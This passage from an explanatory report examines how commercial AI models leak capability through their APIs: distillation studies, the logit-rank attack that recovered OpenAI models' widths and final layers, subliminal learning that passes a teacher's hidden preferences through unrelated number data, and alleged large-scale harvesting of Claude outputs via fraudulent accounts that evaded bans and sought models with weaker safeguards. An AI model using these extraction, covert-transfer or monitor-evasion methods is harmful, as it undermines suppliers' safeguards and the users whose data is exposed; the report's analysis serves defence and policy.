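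An API customer always meets the condition about the teacher, since the supplier has already paid to train it. The condition about budgets implies that the advantage should matter most to a developer with few chips and fade as the number of chips grows. These conclusions may not carry over to competition mathematics, because cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text and is not a direct measure of mathematical skill. The requirement of "enough data" is also hard to meet for difficult reasoning, because a developer has few sources other than a strong model for hundreds of thousands of long, correct solutions.

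### Tasks with many steps

Much of the newer work is about agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Agents are harder to copy because a student that makes a mistake partway through a task ends up in a situation that the teacher's transcript doesn't cover. Many researchers therefore use on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teacher's guidance on the student's own attempts.

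*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) comes closest to measuring a leak. A black-box teacher gives the student advice in words, and training then scores the student's own attempts in light of that advice. The full method reached 59.8 points, compared with 52.1 when the researchers replaced the teacher's advice with the student's own verified successes. The teacher's outputs therefore added 7.7 points over a form of self-training that needs no supplier. Simply imitating the teacher's responses reached 55.4, only 3.3 points above self-training.

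The researchers also let a student consult the teacher during training without the distillation step. That student scored only 47.5, so the advice did little lasting good unless the developer trained the student on it. With the full method, a student with 9 billion weights scored 30.3 without an adviser on two outside tests of software and command-line work, while a 35-billion-weight model of the same generation scored 30.6.

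*ActionOPD* (2026) gives some evidence that such gains carry over to new tasks. After training in two environments, its students, with 4 and 8 billion weights, scored 3.3 to 6.9 points higher on average across four tests not used in training. The stronger of two teachers produced the better students, and a DeepSeek teacher could train a Qwen student even though the two model families divide text into tokens differently. The gains are measured against the students before this training, the baseline that *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) recommends. The leak is presumably smaller than these gains, since other training would have helped the students too.

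The teacher must also be able to do something that the student cannot. In one comparison in *Agentic-OPD* (2026), the teacher was the student model itself, given extra information. Three students trained this way finished within one point of their starting scores, well behind reinforcement learning. The paper's own method uses earlier versions of the student as teachers, but only where they still do better than the current version. It beat reinforcement learning by 2.6 to 7.4 points on search tasks. A developer can evidently get some of the benefit of distillation without using anyone else's model.

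### Why the results differ

Better base models explain much of the difference between the 2023 and 2025 results. Gudibande and colleagues used early open models with at most 13 billion weights, while DeepSeek could start from much better ones. Size alone doesn't determine the result, since DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight Llama student scored 70.0 on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with less than half as many weights. The pessimistic conclusion of 2023 was correct for the base models of the time, and the explanation behind it also fits the later successes.

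ChatGPT's answers in 2023 contained conclusions and some explanation, but R1's samples also included the working, often thousands of tokens of it. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested the effect of training on such working, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model scored under 1% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52% and 55% when the training data included reasoning traces from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models.

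The effect was far smaller on MATH, a harder set. The student scored 11.3% after training on final answers alone and between 12.1% and 16.3% after training on traces. A student this small may be unable to follow the harder solutions. The fairest comparison would have used worked solutions written by people, which exist for GSM8K. A student trained on those would presumably have beaten 3.4%, so the 50-point gap overstates the leak.

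What a student learns also depends on which subjects the samples cover. The 2023 imitators improved on factual questions only when the training data was full of factual questions. Three-quarters of R1's samples were mathematics and programming, and distillation's largest gains over reinforcement learning came on AIME and LiveCodeBench. General science made up little more than 1% of the samples, and the gain on GPQA Diamond was 7.1 points. The tests differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the earlier finding. Training a student to be good at everything requires teacher outputs on every subject. Gudibande and colleagues thought that this would take a collection of text far closer in size to a base model's original training data.

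### What the student's developer must supply

A developer who trains a student model on a teacher's answers still has to supply the questions. DeepSeek had large collections of problems with known answers or automatic tests, so it could discard wrong solutions before training any student on them. A customer without such checks would train on the teacher's mistakes too. s1 also depended on someone knowing which 1,000 questions to ask.

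The base model is by far the most expensive ingredient. DeepSeek trained R1's base on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,400 times as much text as the whole distillation set. Developers of student models can avoid that expense only because companies such as Alibaba and Meta publish their base models. If those companies stopped, a country without a large training programme could keep distilling new teachers into old base models, but the returns would probably diminish.

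The distillation itself is cheap. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Two or three passes over DeepSeek's samples with a 32-billion-weight student would therefore take 1,000 to 2,000 hours on one of DeepSeek's H800 chips, if the chip ran at 40% of its top speed. That would cost a few thousand dollars at the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek's researchers assume. They put the cost of creating the samples at $10,000. A customer who paid a supplier, say, $10 per million tokens would spend $43,000 on the same amount of text, and more to have that much left after discarding wrong answers. DeepSeek estimates that it spent about $284,000 on reinforcement learning for R1 and the experimental version before it, on top of the cost of the base model.

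Some forms of transfer need no training. *D-Skill* (2026) describes a method that compares a teacher's and a student's records of the same tasks and condenses the differences into written instructions for the student, called a skill. The researchers tested it on spreadsheets, household tasks in a text simulation and chess puzzles without changing the student's weights. A shortage of training chips would not prevent a developer from using this method, but the developer would still need a student that can follow the instructions and enough computing power to run it.

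## Recovering part of OpenAI's models through the API: what outputs reveal about design

Urenco's customers never see a centrifuge drawing, and they can learn little more from the isotopes in their fuel than what type of machine enriched it. An AI company's equivalent secrets are its model's dimensions and weights, its training data and its training recipe. In 2024, researchers showed that a small part of this information could be recovered through an API, even though selling access that way is supposed to keep all of it with the supplier.

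### How logits give away a model's width

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last list before the output is the hidden vector, and its length is the model's width. To get the logits, the model multiplies the hidden vector by a fixed table of weights, its final layer:

z = W × h

Here h is the hidden vector, z is the list of logits (one for each token in the vocabulary), and W has a row for every token and a column for every entry of h. The vector h depends on the input text, but W is the same for every text.

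A toy model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of 2 could have (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1) as the rows of W. A hidden vector (a, b) then gives the logits (a, b, a + b, 2a − b), so the third logit is always the sum of the first two. The hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1), and every other logit vector the model can produce is a weighted sum of those two. For example, (3, 2) gives (3, 2, 5, 4), which is three times the first plus twice the second. All the logit vectors therefore lie in a single plane, and they would still do so if the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, because the hidden vector has only two numbers.

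Real models have the same property on a larger scale. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so each logit vector contained 32,000 numbers, but a model's logit vectors together had at most 8,192 independent directions. Someone with enough complete logit vectors from a model can find its width by counting the independent directions, a number mathematicians call the rank.

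Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, checked this on six open models whose widths were public. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic makes the count slightly imprecise, but for five of the models it was exact or off by one. For GPT-2 Small, the count was 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The logits also reveal most of W itself, with one ambiguity that no amount of data removes. Doubling a column of W and halving the matching entry of every hidden vector would leave the logits unchanged. More generally,

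W × h = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h)

for any square table G that has an inverse. An outsider can therefore recover W × G but can't tell what G is.

### What the attack recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the method on five of its commercial models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
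|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

These prices are very low, but the final layer is a very small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-weight LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers beneath it, because the calculations there are not simple multiplications, so the rank argument no longer applies. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer.

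The attack revealed nothing about the training data or recipe. Other researchers have recovered training data from models by different means. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly word-for-word passages from books, and in a few cases whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This proves that the text was in the training data, which matters in a copyright case. It is much less useful to a rival developer, who could have bought the books and still wouldn't know how Anthropic selected and mixed its data.

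Leaking a model's width gives away very little capability. The dimensions of good open-weight models are public, so a developer who wants to know what width works can look them up instead of attacking OpenAI. The width of a secret model does hint at its total size, which competitors would like to know, but knowing the size doesn't give them the ability to train such a model.

### Tighter APIs and later attempts

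OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. The attack relied on logit bias, a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and it was about ten times cheaper when the API also returned probabilities. Removing or restricting such features hurts some customers, who used logit bias to keep a model's output within set constraints. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which describes the same weakness, argued that suppliers had no need to change their practice, because customers could use the method to notice when a supplier had quietly altered a model, and this benefit outweighed the harm.

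The providers evidently judged this differently. When *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) appeared, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave customers access to token probabilities, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated a model's depth (the number of layers) and total number of weights, as well as its width, through an API that returns only the probability of the token it picked. Their method also uses response times. On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models with more than three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53% on average.

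These estimates are expensive. The median attack consumed about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 even at $1 per million tokens. DeepSeek's entire distillation set had only about one-ninetieth as many. A customer who could get that much text despite the supplier's rate limits would do far better to train a student model on it. Ellis and colleagues didn't test any commercial API, and their largest model had 30 billion weights.

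Even if a supplier hides a model's probabilities, outsiders can roughly estimate its size from its answers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) does this by testing how many obscure facts a model knows, such as the founding year of a minor museum. A model has to store these facts in its weights, and larger models know more of them. Li calibrated 1,400 questions on 93 open models, and the resulting estimates are good to within a factor of about three either way, so a model that appears to have a trillion weights could have 350 billion or three trillion. Li says this is less precise than the usual method of working backwards from a supplier's prices and speed, so here too outsiders can make a better estimate without using the model's answers.

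Some theoretical work examines how to recover a model's inner weights from its outputs. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the words of a text to one another, but in a simplified setting that the paper says has no immediate implications. Outsiders can now estimate more things about a model than they could in 2024, but later work has not recovered more of a commercial model's weights than Carlini and colleagues did that year.

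### A preference for owls

A model's outputs can carry information about the model even when nobody tries to extract it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's preference from teacher-generated data unrelated to that preference.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They discarded any reply that wasn't purely numbers in the right format. The student model started as a copy of the teacher without the instruction. They trained it on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it to name its favourite animal. They also trained a control student on numbers from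 a model without the instruction.

The students often named the teacher's animal, and the method also worked when the teacher favored a person. A Qwen student whose teacher admired Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Yet a statistical test could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from the control's, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.5.

The effect is real but inconsistent. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal, and Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models with this kind of instruction. The training data does not have to be numbers, however. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students learned from a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text, and their preference for dolphins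 rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18 when it contradicted the preference.

For an API customer, the important limit is that preferences transfer poorly between different base models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that, in the original experiment, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen student. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found a little transfer between base models in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences from a Qwen teacher that preferred cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none before training.

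Preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose, but the prose may contain hints of the preference. Feng and colleagues examined a published set of answers from a teacher model that favored Catholicism. The answers had already been filtered to remove any sign of that preference, but they found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200. A stricter filter cut the effect by about half in one set of student models.

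*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation for why the base model matters. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal vectors in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can best imitate those numbers by shifting its own vectors in the same direction, which makes it fond of cats too. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote, nearly all of the effect disappeared. In a model with different weights, the direction that represents cats affects numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers doesn't shift the student in that direction.

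It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition sets how many independent directions it can change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at middling ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when its instructions called it ChatGPT, as they had during training, and in 1% when they called it Qwen.

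Feng and colleagues dispute the title's claim, and they seem to be right that LoRA is not essential. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as rank increased. With enough data, it appeared even when they trained all the weights. But they chose the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer. When they chose them by how well the student predicted new number sequences, as a developer normally would, the preferences for owls and dogs hardly transferred.

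Dubiński and colleagues have shown that skills can pass between models in the same way as a preference for an animal. They trained a teacher model to count the letters in a string of words, and it was correct 95% of the time. A student with the same base model improved from 27% to 60% after training on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, transferred in part when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities and not at all when it trained only on text.

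This route works mainly for someone who has the same base model. Customers of GPT, Claude or Gemini don't have it, because the developers keep their base models private. The risk is greater for a company that adapts an open-weight model and sells access to it, since every customer can download the original.

### Copying behaviour without the design

Ordinary distillation does not require knowing the teacher model's width or the contents of its layers. The Qwen and Llama students that DeepSeek trained on R1's samples kept their own dimensions, which differed from R1's.

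Knowing a supplier's design would not have saved much of that work either. A developer who learned the exact width and depth of a leading model would still have to train their own. A training recipe might be more useful, but none of this research extracts one.

An AI company could therefore guard its model's architecture as closely as Urenco's governments guard centrifuge technology, and a customer could still copy much of the model's behaviour by saving its answers and training another model on them.

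## Chinese developers' use of Claude, GPT and Gemini, 2024 to 2026

The student models in DeepSeek's published experiments learned from DeepSeek's own teacher model. American AI companies say that DeepSeek and several of its Chinese competitors have also trained models on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, without permission and on a far larger scale. These campaigns come closer than any laboratory experiment to showing how much capability a commercial API leaks. But nearly all the evidence comes from the accusers, and there is no control group of similar developers who did not use the American models.

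### The accusations and the replies

In 2025, after the success of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Google published its own warning. Toner told the Senate that all three leading American companies considered the practice a breach of their terms of service.

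Anthropic, the third company, published the most detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these companies should not have had accounts. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that none of the three had responded by the time it published.

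Anthropic based the attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and traces of the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same activity on their own platforms confirmed its findings. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the requests matched the company's published product plans. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic published its conclusions and not the logs, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips to China.

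A second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September and described campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February.

| Company | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million exchanges | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |
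| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total. The count for DeepSeek over two weeks in July is about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of that growth may reflect better detection.

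The US government also accused Chinese developers on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and said they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's September list differs slightly, as it includes Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun.

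The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry added that American developers had themselves disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson crediting China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". The six companies did not immediately respond to Shepard, who wrote *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

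The argument that everyone distils is a defence of the practice and does not settle whether these companies did what the agencies describe. The comparison with American developers also leaves out permission, since a company that publishes its weights generally expects others to build on them. Permission does not matter for measuring a leak, though, because a student model learns just as much from answers its developer had no right to collect.

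### Sixteen million exchanges in proportion

The 16 million exchanges in the February report are about 20 times the 804,745 samples DeepSeek used to train its six student models. If the exchanges average 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, they contain 32 billion tokens. That is about 0.2% of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount DeepSeek used for R1's base model. If they average 5,355 tokens, as DeepSeek's own samples did, the share is 0.6%. At 2,000 tokens each, the 190 million exchanges in the September report contain 380 billion tokens, or 2.5% of that training set.

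The guess may well be too low. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic in its fight against distillation. A single trillion spread over 190 million exchanges would be more than 5,000 tokens each. (Customers pay for the text they send as well as the text they receive, and a programming agent sends much of the same text again at every step, so a good part of those trillions would have been useless for training.)

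The harvested answers amount to very little text compared with what goes into a base model, and nobody could build a base model from them. But there are far more of them than it has taken to change a finished base model's behaviour. Muennighoff and colleagues, for example, trained their mathematics student model on only 1,000 examples. Neither comparison settles much, but the second is more useful because these companies already had base models.

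The number of exchanges also differs from the number of training examples. Moonshot forwarded many of its own customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of the replies. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it had already collected.

At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, 380 billion tokens would cost $3.8 million. Training a 32-billion-weight student model on all of them once would take about 50,000 hours on one H800 chip, which would cost around $100,000 at $2 an hour.

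That second figure counts against one of Anthropic's arguments. In February, Anthropic said that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit both distillation and ordinary training. But imitating a teacher's answers takes few chips by a large developer's standards. The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, where the student must generate millions of its own attempts, and for much larger students.

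In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI object that DeepSeek's publicly quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The purchase price of that data can't be most of what is missing, since 100 billion tokens would cost only $1 million at $10 per million tokens. If the accusation is right, most of the missing cost is what OpenAI and Anthropic spent to build the models that DeepSeek distilled.

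### A problem with the advisory's dates

According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. This can't be right as written, because the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. Both came out after the period the advisory gives, and well after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Even Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1.

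The agencies probably use "R1" and "V3" as names for whole model families. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and kept releasing models under the V3 name until the end of that year, so it could have trained a late V3 model on GPT-5 outputs. If so, the list makes sense, but the end date is wrong.

The distinction matters for the original R1. Of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the smaller GPT-4 versions were on sale before R1 appeared, and none of them wrote long reasoning traces. DeepSeek might have used their answers to improve R1's writing or general knowledge, but R1 can't have learned to reason by copying their traces. DeepSeek's published account, which credits reinforcement learning, is still the better explanation. This doesn't rule out copying for later versions of R1, because by then there were reasoning models to copy.

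It is also odd that GPT-oss-20b is among the models Moonshot allegedly exploited. Its weights are open, so Moonshot could have downloaded it and collected as many answers as it liked without an OpenAI account.

The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best generally available model, to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says the campaigns since February targeted its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out. Either way, the advisory is more trustworthy on the general claim that these companies distilled American models than on which American model was used to train which Chinese one.

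### How much the outputs helped

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development strategy, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because the scale shows how much the companies wanted the outputs, and they may have wanted them that much just to gain a few points on a benchmark, since the outputs were cheap and their competitors were collecting them too.

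Toner, however, thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so quickly. She told the senators that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative and that a policy assuming otherwise would be a mistake. She also pointed to thefts that did not involve model outputs. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how it develops its technology. In 2026 a court convicted a former Google employee of stealing large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips.

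Toner testified in April, when the largest public count was 16 million exchanges. The September figures are a reason to rate distillation's contribution somewhat higher than she did, but they don't affect her main point that distillation can only replace some stages of a longer process.

Outputs also leak capability only to the extent that they give the recipient more than its best alternative would, and by 2026 that alternative was quite good. R1's weights have been free to download since January 2025, and the model shows its reasoning, so a developer who only wanted many worked solutions could have generated them with R1 instead of using fraudulent accounts. Measuring how much capability Claude leaked would require comparing a model trained on Claude's outputs with the same model trained on outputs from the best free alternative. Nobody has published that comparison for any of these companies.

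The companies' behaviour suggests they expected to benefit from the difference. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It evidently thought the new model could provide useful training data that the previous one couldn't. The campaigns also concentrated on programming, tool use and long tasks for agents, where good training data is scarce.

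Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the companies collected, though its September report gives no figures. Anthropic says it also found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities from exchanges that contained little about either subject. This would fit the experiment by Hinton and colleagues in which a network learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one.

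The short lag between American and Chinese models does not show whether Chinese developers are copying, because competent teams working a few months behind would produce the same lag. TechInformed noted in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all had models in the top 15 on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. The agencies credit distillation with narrowing the gap, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). A change in the lag would be more informative. If American companies did cut off the supply of outputs and the gap then widened, distillation must have mattered more than Toner supposed.

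AP quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". A model trained only by distillation will struggle to surpass the model it imitates, but its developer can then train it by reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a model to imitate.

Test results for these models may also be unreliable. Anthropic says that Moonshot, without telling its customers, passed some of their requests to Claude and returned the answers as Kimi's, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used its models through outside programming tools. Anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services while this was happening may have been testing Claude. Testers who run the published weights on their own computers avoid this problem.

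### Claude as examiner

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, so not all of the exchanges were answers for a student model to copy.

The kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1 needs a score for every attempt at a question. In mathematics, a simple program can score attempts by comparing the final answer with the correct one. No such program exists for legal memos or customer service, but another developer's strong language model can score the attempts, and the model being trained then learns from its own highest-scoring ones.

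A grade might be only a few tokens long, so counting tokens understates this kind of leak. Grading a full training run still takes many requests. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model involved over five million attempts. If each of the 150,000 exchanges in the February report had graded one attempt, they would have covered about 3% of such a run.

Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude in similar ways, according to Anthropic's September report. Zhipu had it score and filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi had it reconstruct the software environments of past programming sessions from records of those sessions, presumably so that a model could practise in them. Ordinary distillation is limited by the need for the student model's developer to supply good questions and some way of discarding wrong answers. These uses weaken that limit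 because the supplier's model can help with both.

### Outputs as engineering help

Several of the companies also used Claude for engineering work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and refine code for its internal software. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models, to create reinforcement learning environments, and to advance its research on model architecture. SenseTime used Claude to write the program that prepared its distillation data, and then to launch and monitor training runs.

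Whether Chinese developers' use of these models counts as a leak depends on what the developers keep after losing access. The model's help stops when the account closes, but they can still use a training program or a library of practice environments that it helped them build. In a hypothetical case, a team needs twelve months to build such a library by hand, nine with the best open-weight programming assistant, and seven with Claude. The leak is then two months, because anyone could have saved the other three with the open-weight assistant.

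Those numbers could be badly wrong in either direction. Anthropic lists the jobs that Claude did for these companies but not how long they would have taken without it, and even the companies' own engineers might not know. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu have fairly good alternatives because they all make programming models themselves, but they still went to considerable trouble to use Claude. The gains can also compound. If better practice environments produce a better programming model, the company can use that model for the next round of engineering and needs Claude less.

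This is the hardest use for a supplier to notice. A question about why a training run keeps crashing looks the same whether it comes from a university, a bank or Alibaba, because they all use much the same open software. Even distillation requests can look legitimate individually. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Tens of thousands of variations on such prompts, arriving from hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the distillation.

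Engineers at work don't produce that pattern. Their requests vary as much as those from any other software company and arrive at a human pace. The supplier can't identify the customer from the requests, so it has to find out another way. Anthropic can now require identity checks when an account shows signs of operating from China or of reselling access. These checks may catch a disguised customer, but they don't stop a legitimate customer from passing on the help it obtains.

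### What monitoring achieved

In its February report, Anthropic announced better detection, stricter checks on new accounts and more information sharing with other companies. It had also caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But the largest campaigns came afterwards. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Closing accounts evidently raised these companies' costs but didn't stop them.

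In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), Anthropic reported a much better result, estimating from early evidence that the amount of data distillers harvest had fallen by around 90 to 99%. The company combined limits on what customers can do with Claude's reasoning traces, two classifiers (models that sort requests) trained to recognise extraction attempts, and faster bans, which sometimes came less than two hours after a campaign began.

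Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is 10 to 100 times lower. This figure covers reasoning traces and may not apply to ordinary answers, grades or engineering help. Anthropic took the measurements itself and can only count the extraction it detects, so any campaign that evaded the new classifiers undetected would make the reduction look larger than it was.

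If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges had fallen by the same 90% to 99%, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain. The upper figure is nearly as large as the February total, and the lower one is almost twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. The remainder might be enough for a distiller that chose its questions more carefully.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that the model had produced for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. This internal test shows how the model held up against OpenAI's own attackers, whereas Anthropic's figure describes what happened to real traffic. Anthropic admits that it can't tell how long its protections will last, according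 to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

These measures also affect honest customers. Anthropic says that its filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that the filters block before Claude answers, to make repeated attempts expensive, so a customer whose request is wrongly blocked may be charged without getting an answer. Clubic reports that several developers had to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier parts of a conversation.

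Blocking distillation at one company may also just move it elsewhere. Zhipu first tried to distil Fable's cyber skills, ran into its stronger safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and a leading model from another American company. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A supplier's good defences therefore mainly protect that supplier, unless its competitors' defences are about as good.

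Partly for this reason, Toner recommended that companies be free to coordinate. They already share some information about distillation, but she gathered from private conversations that their lawyers advise them to limit this sharing because of antitrust concerns. She asked the Department of Justice to say clearly that joint defence is allowed. The agencies also want companies to compare what they see and to alter their replies to suspected distillers.

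### The trade in saved conversations

A developer can also get Claude's outputs without sending Claude any requests. Some services that resell access to American models keep copies of their users' conversations, often without the users' knowledge, and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime's training data included such conversations, which it had bought from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reselling service under a company with no obvious link to its name. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that its purpose is to collect conversations for training.

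These logs have an advantage over answers that a developer requests for itself, because they include real users' questions. Those questions cover what people need help with, in more variety than a team of researchers would think of. But nobody has checked the answers. DeepSeek could discard R1's wrong solutions because it knew the right ones, whereas the buyer of a million saved conversations has no correct answers to compare them with, only hints such as whether the user later complained.

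The trade also harms the users whose conversations are for sale. They are more clearly its victims than Anthropic, which counts itself as one. The conversations that Chinese developers passed to Claude contained names, email addresses, company documents and, in one case, working passwords for a Russian government database.

The original requests may not look suspicious to a supplier, because they come from ordinary people with ordinary questions, and the copying happens on someone else's computer after the supplier has sent the answer. Anthropic can look for unauthorised resellers and shut down their accounts, which stops new conversations, but it cannot recall the old ones. A vendor can sell the same file of conversations to both SenseTime and a competitor.

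## Hidden and altered reasoning: restricting what the recipient sees

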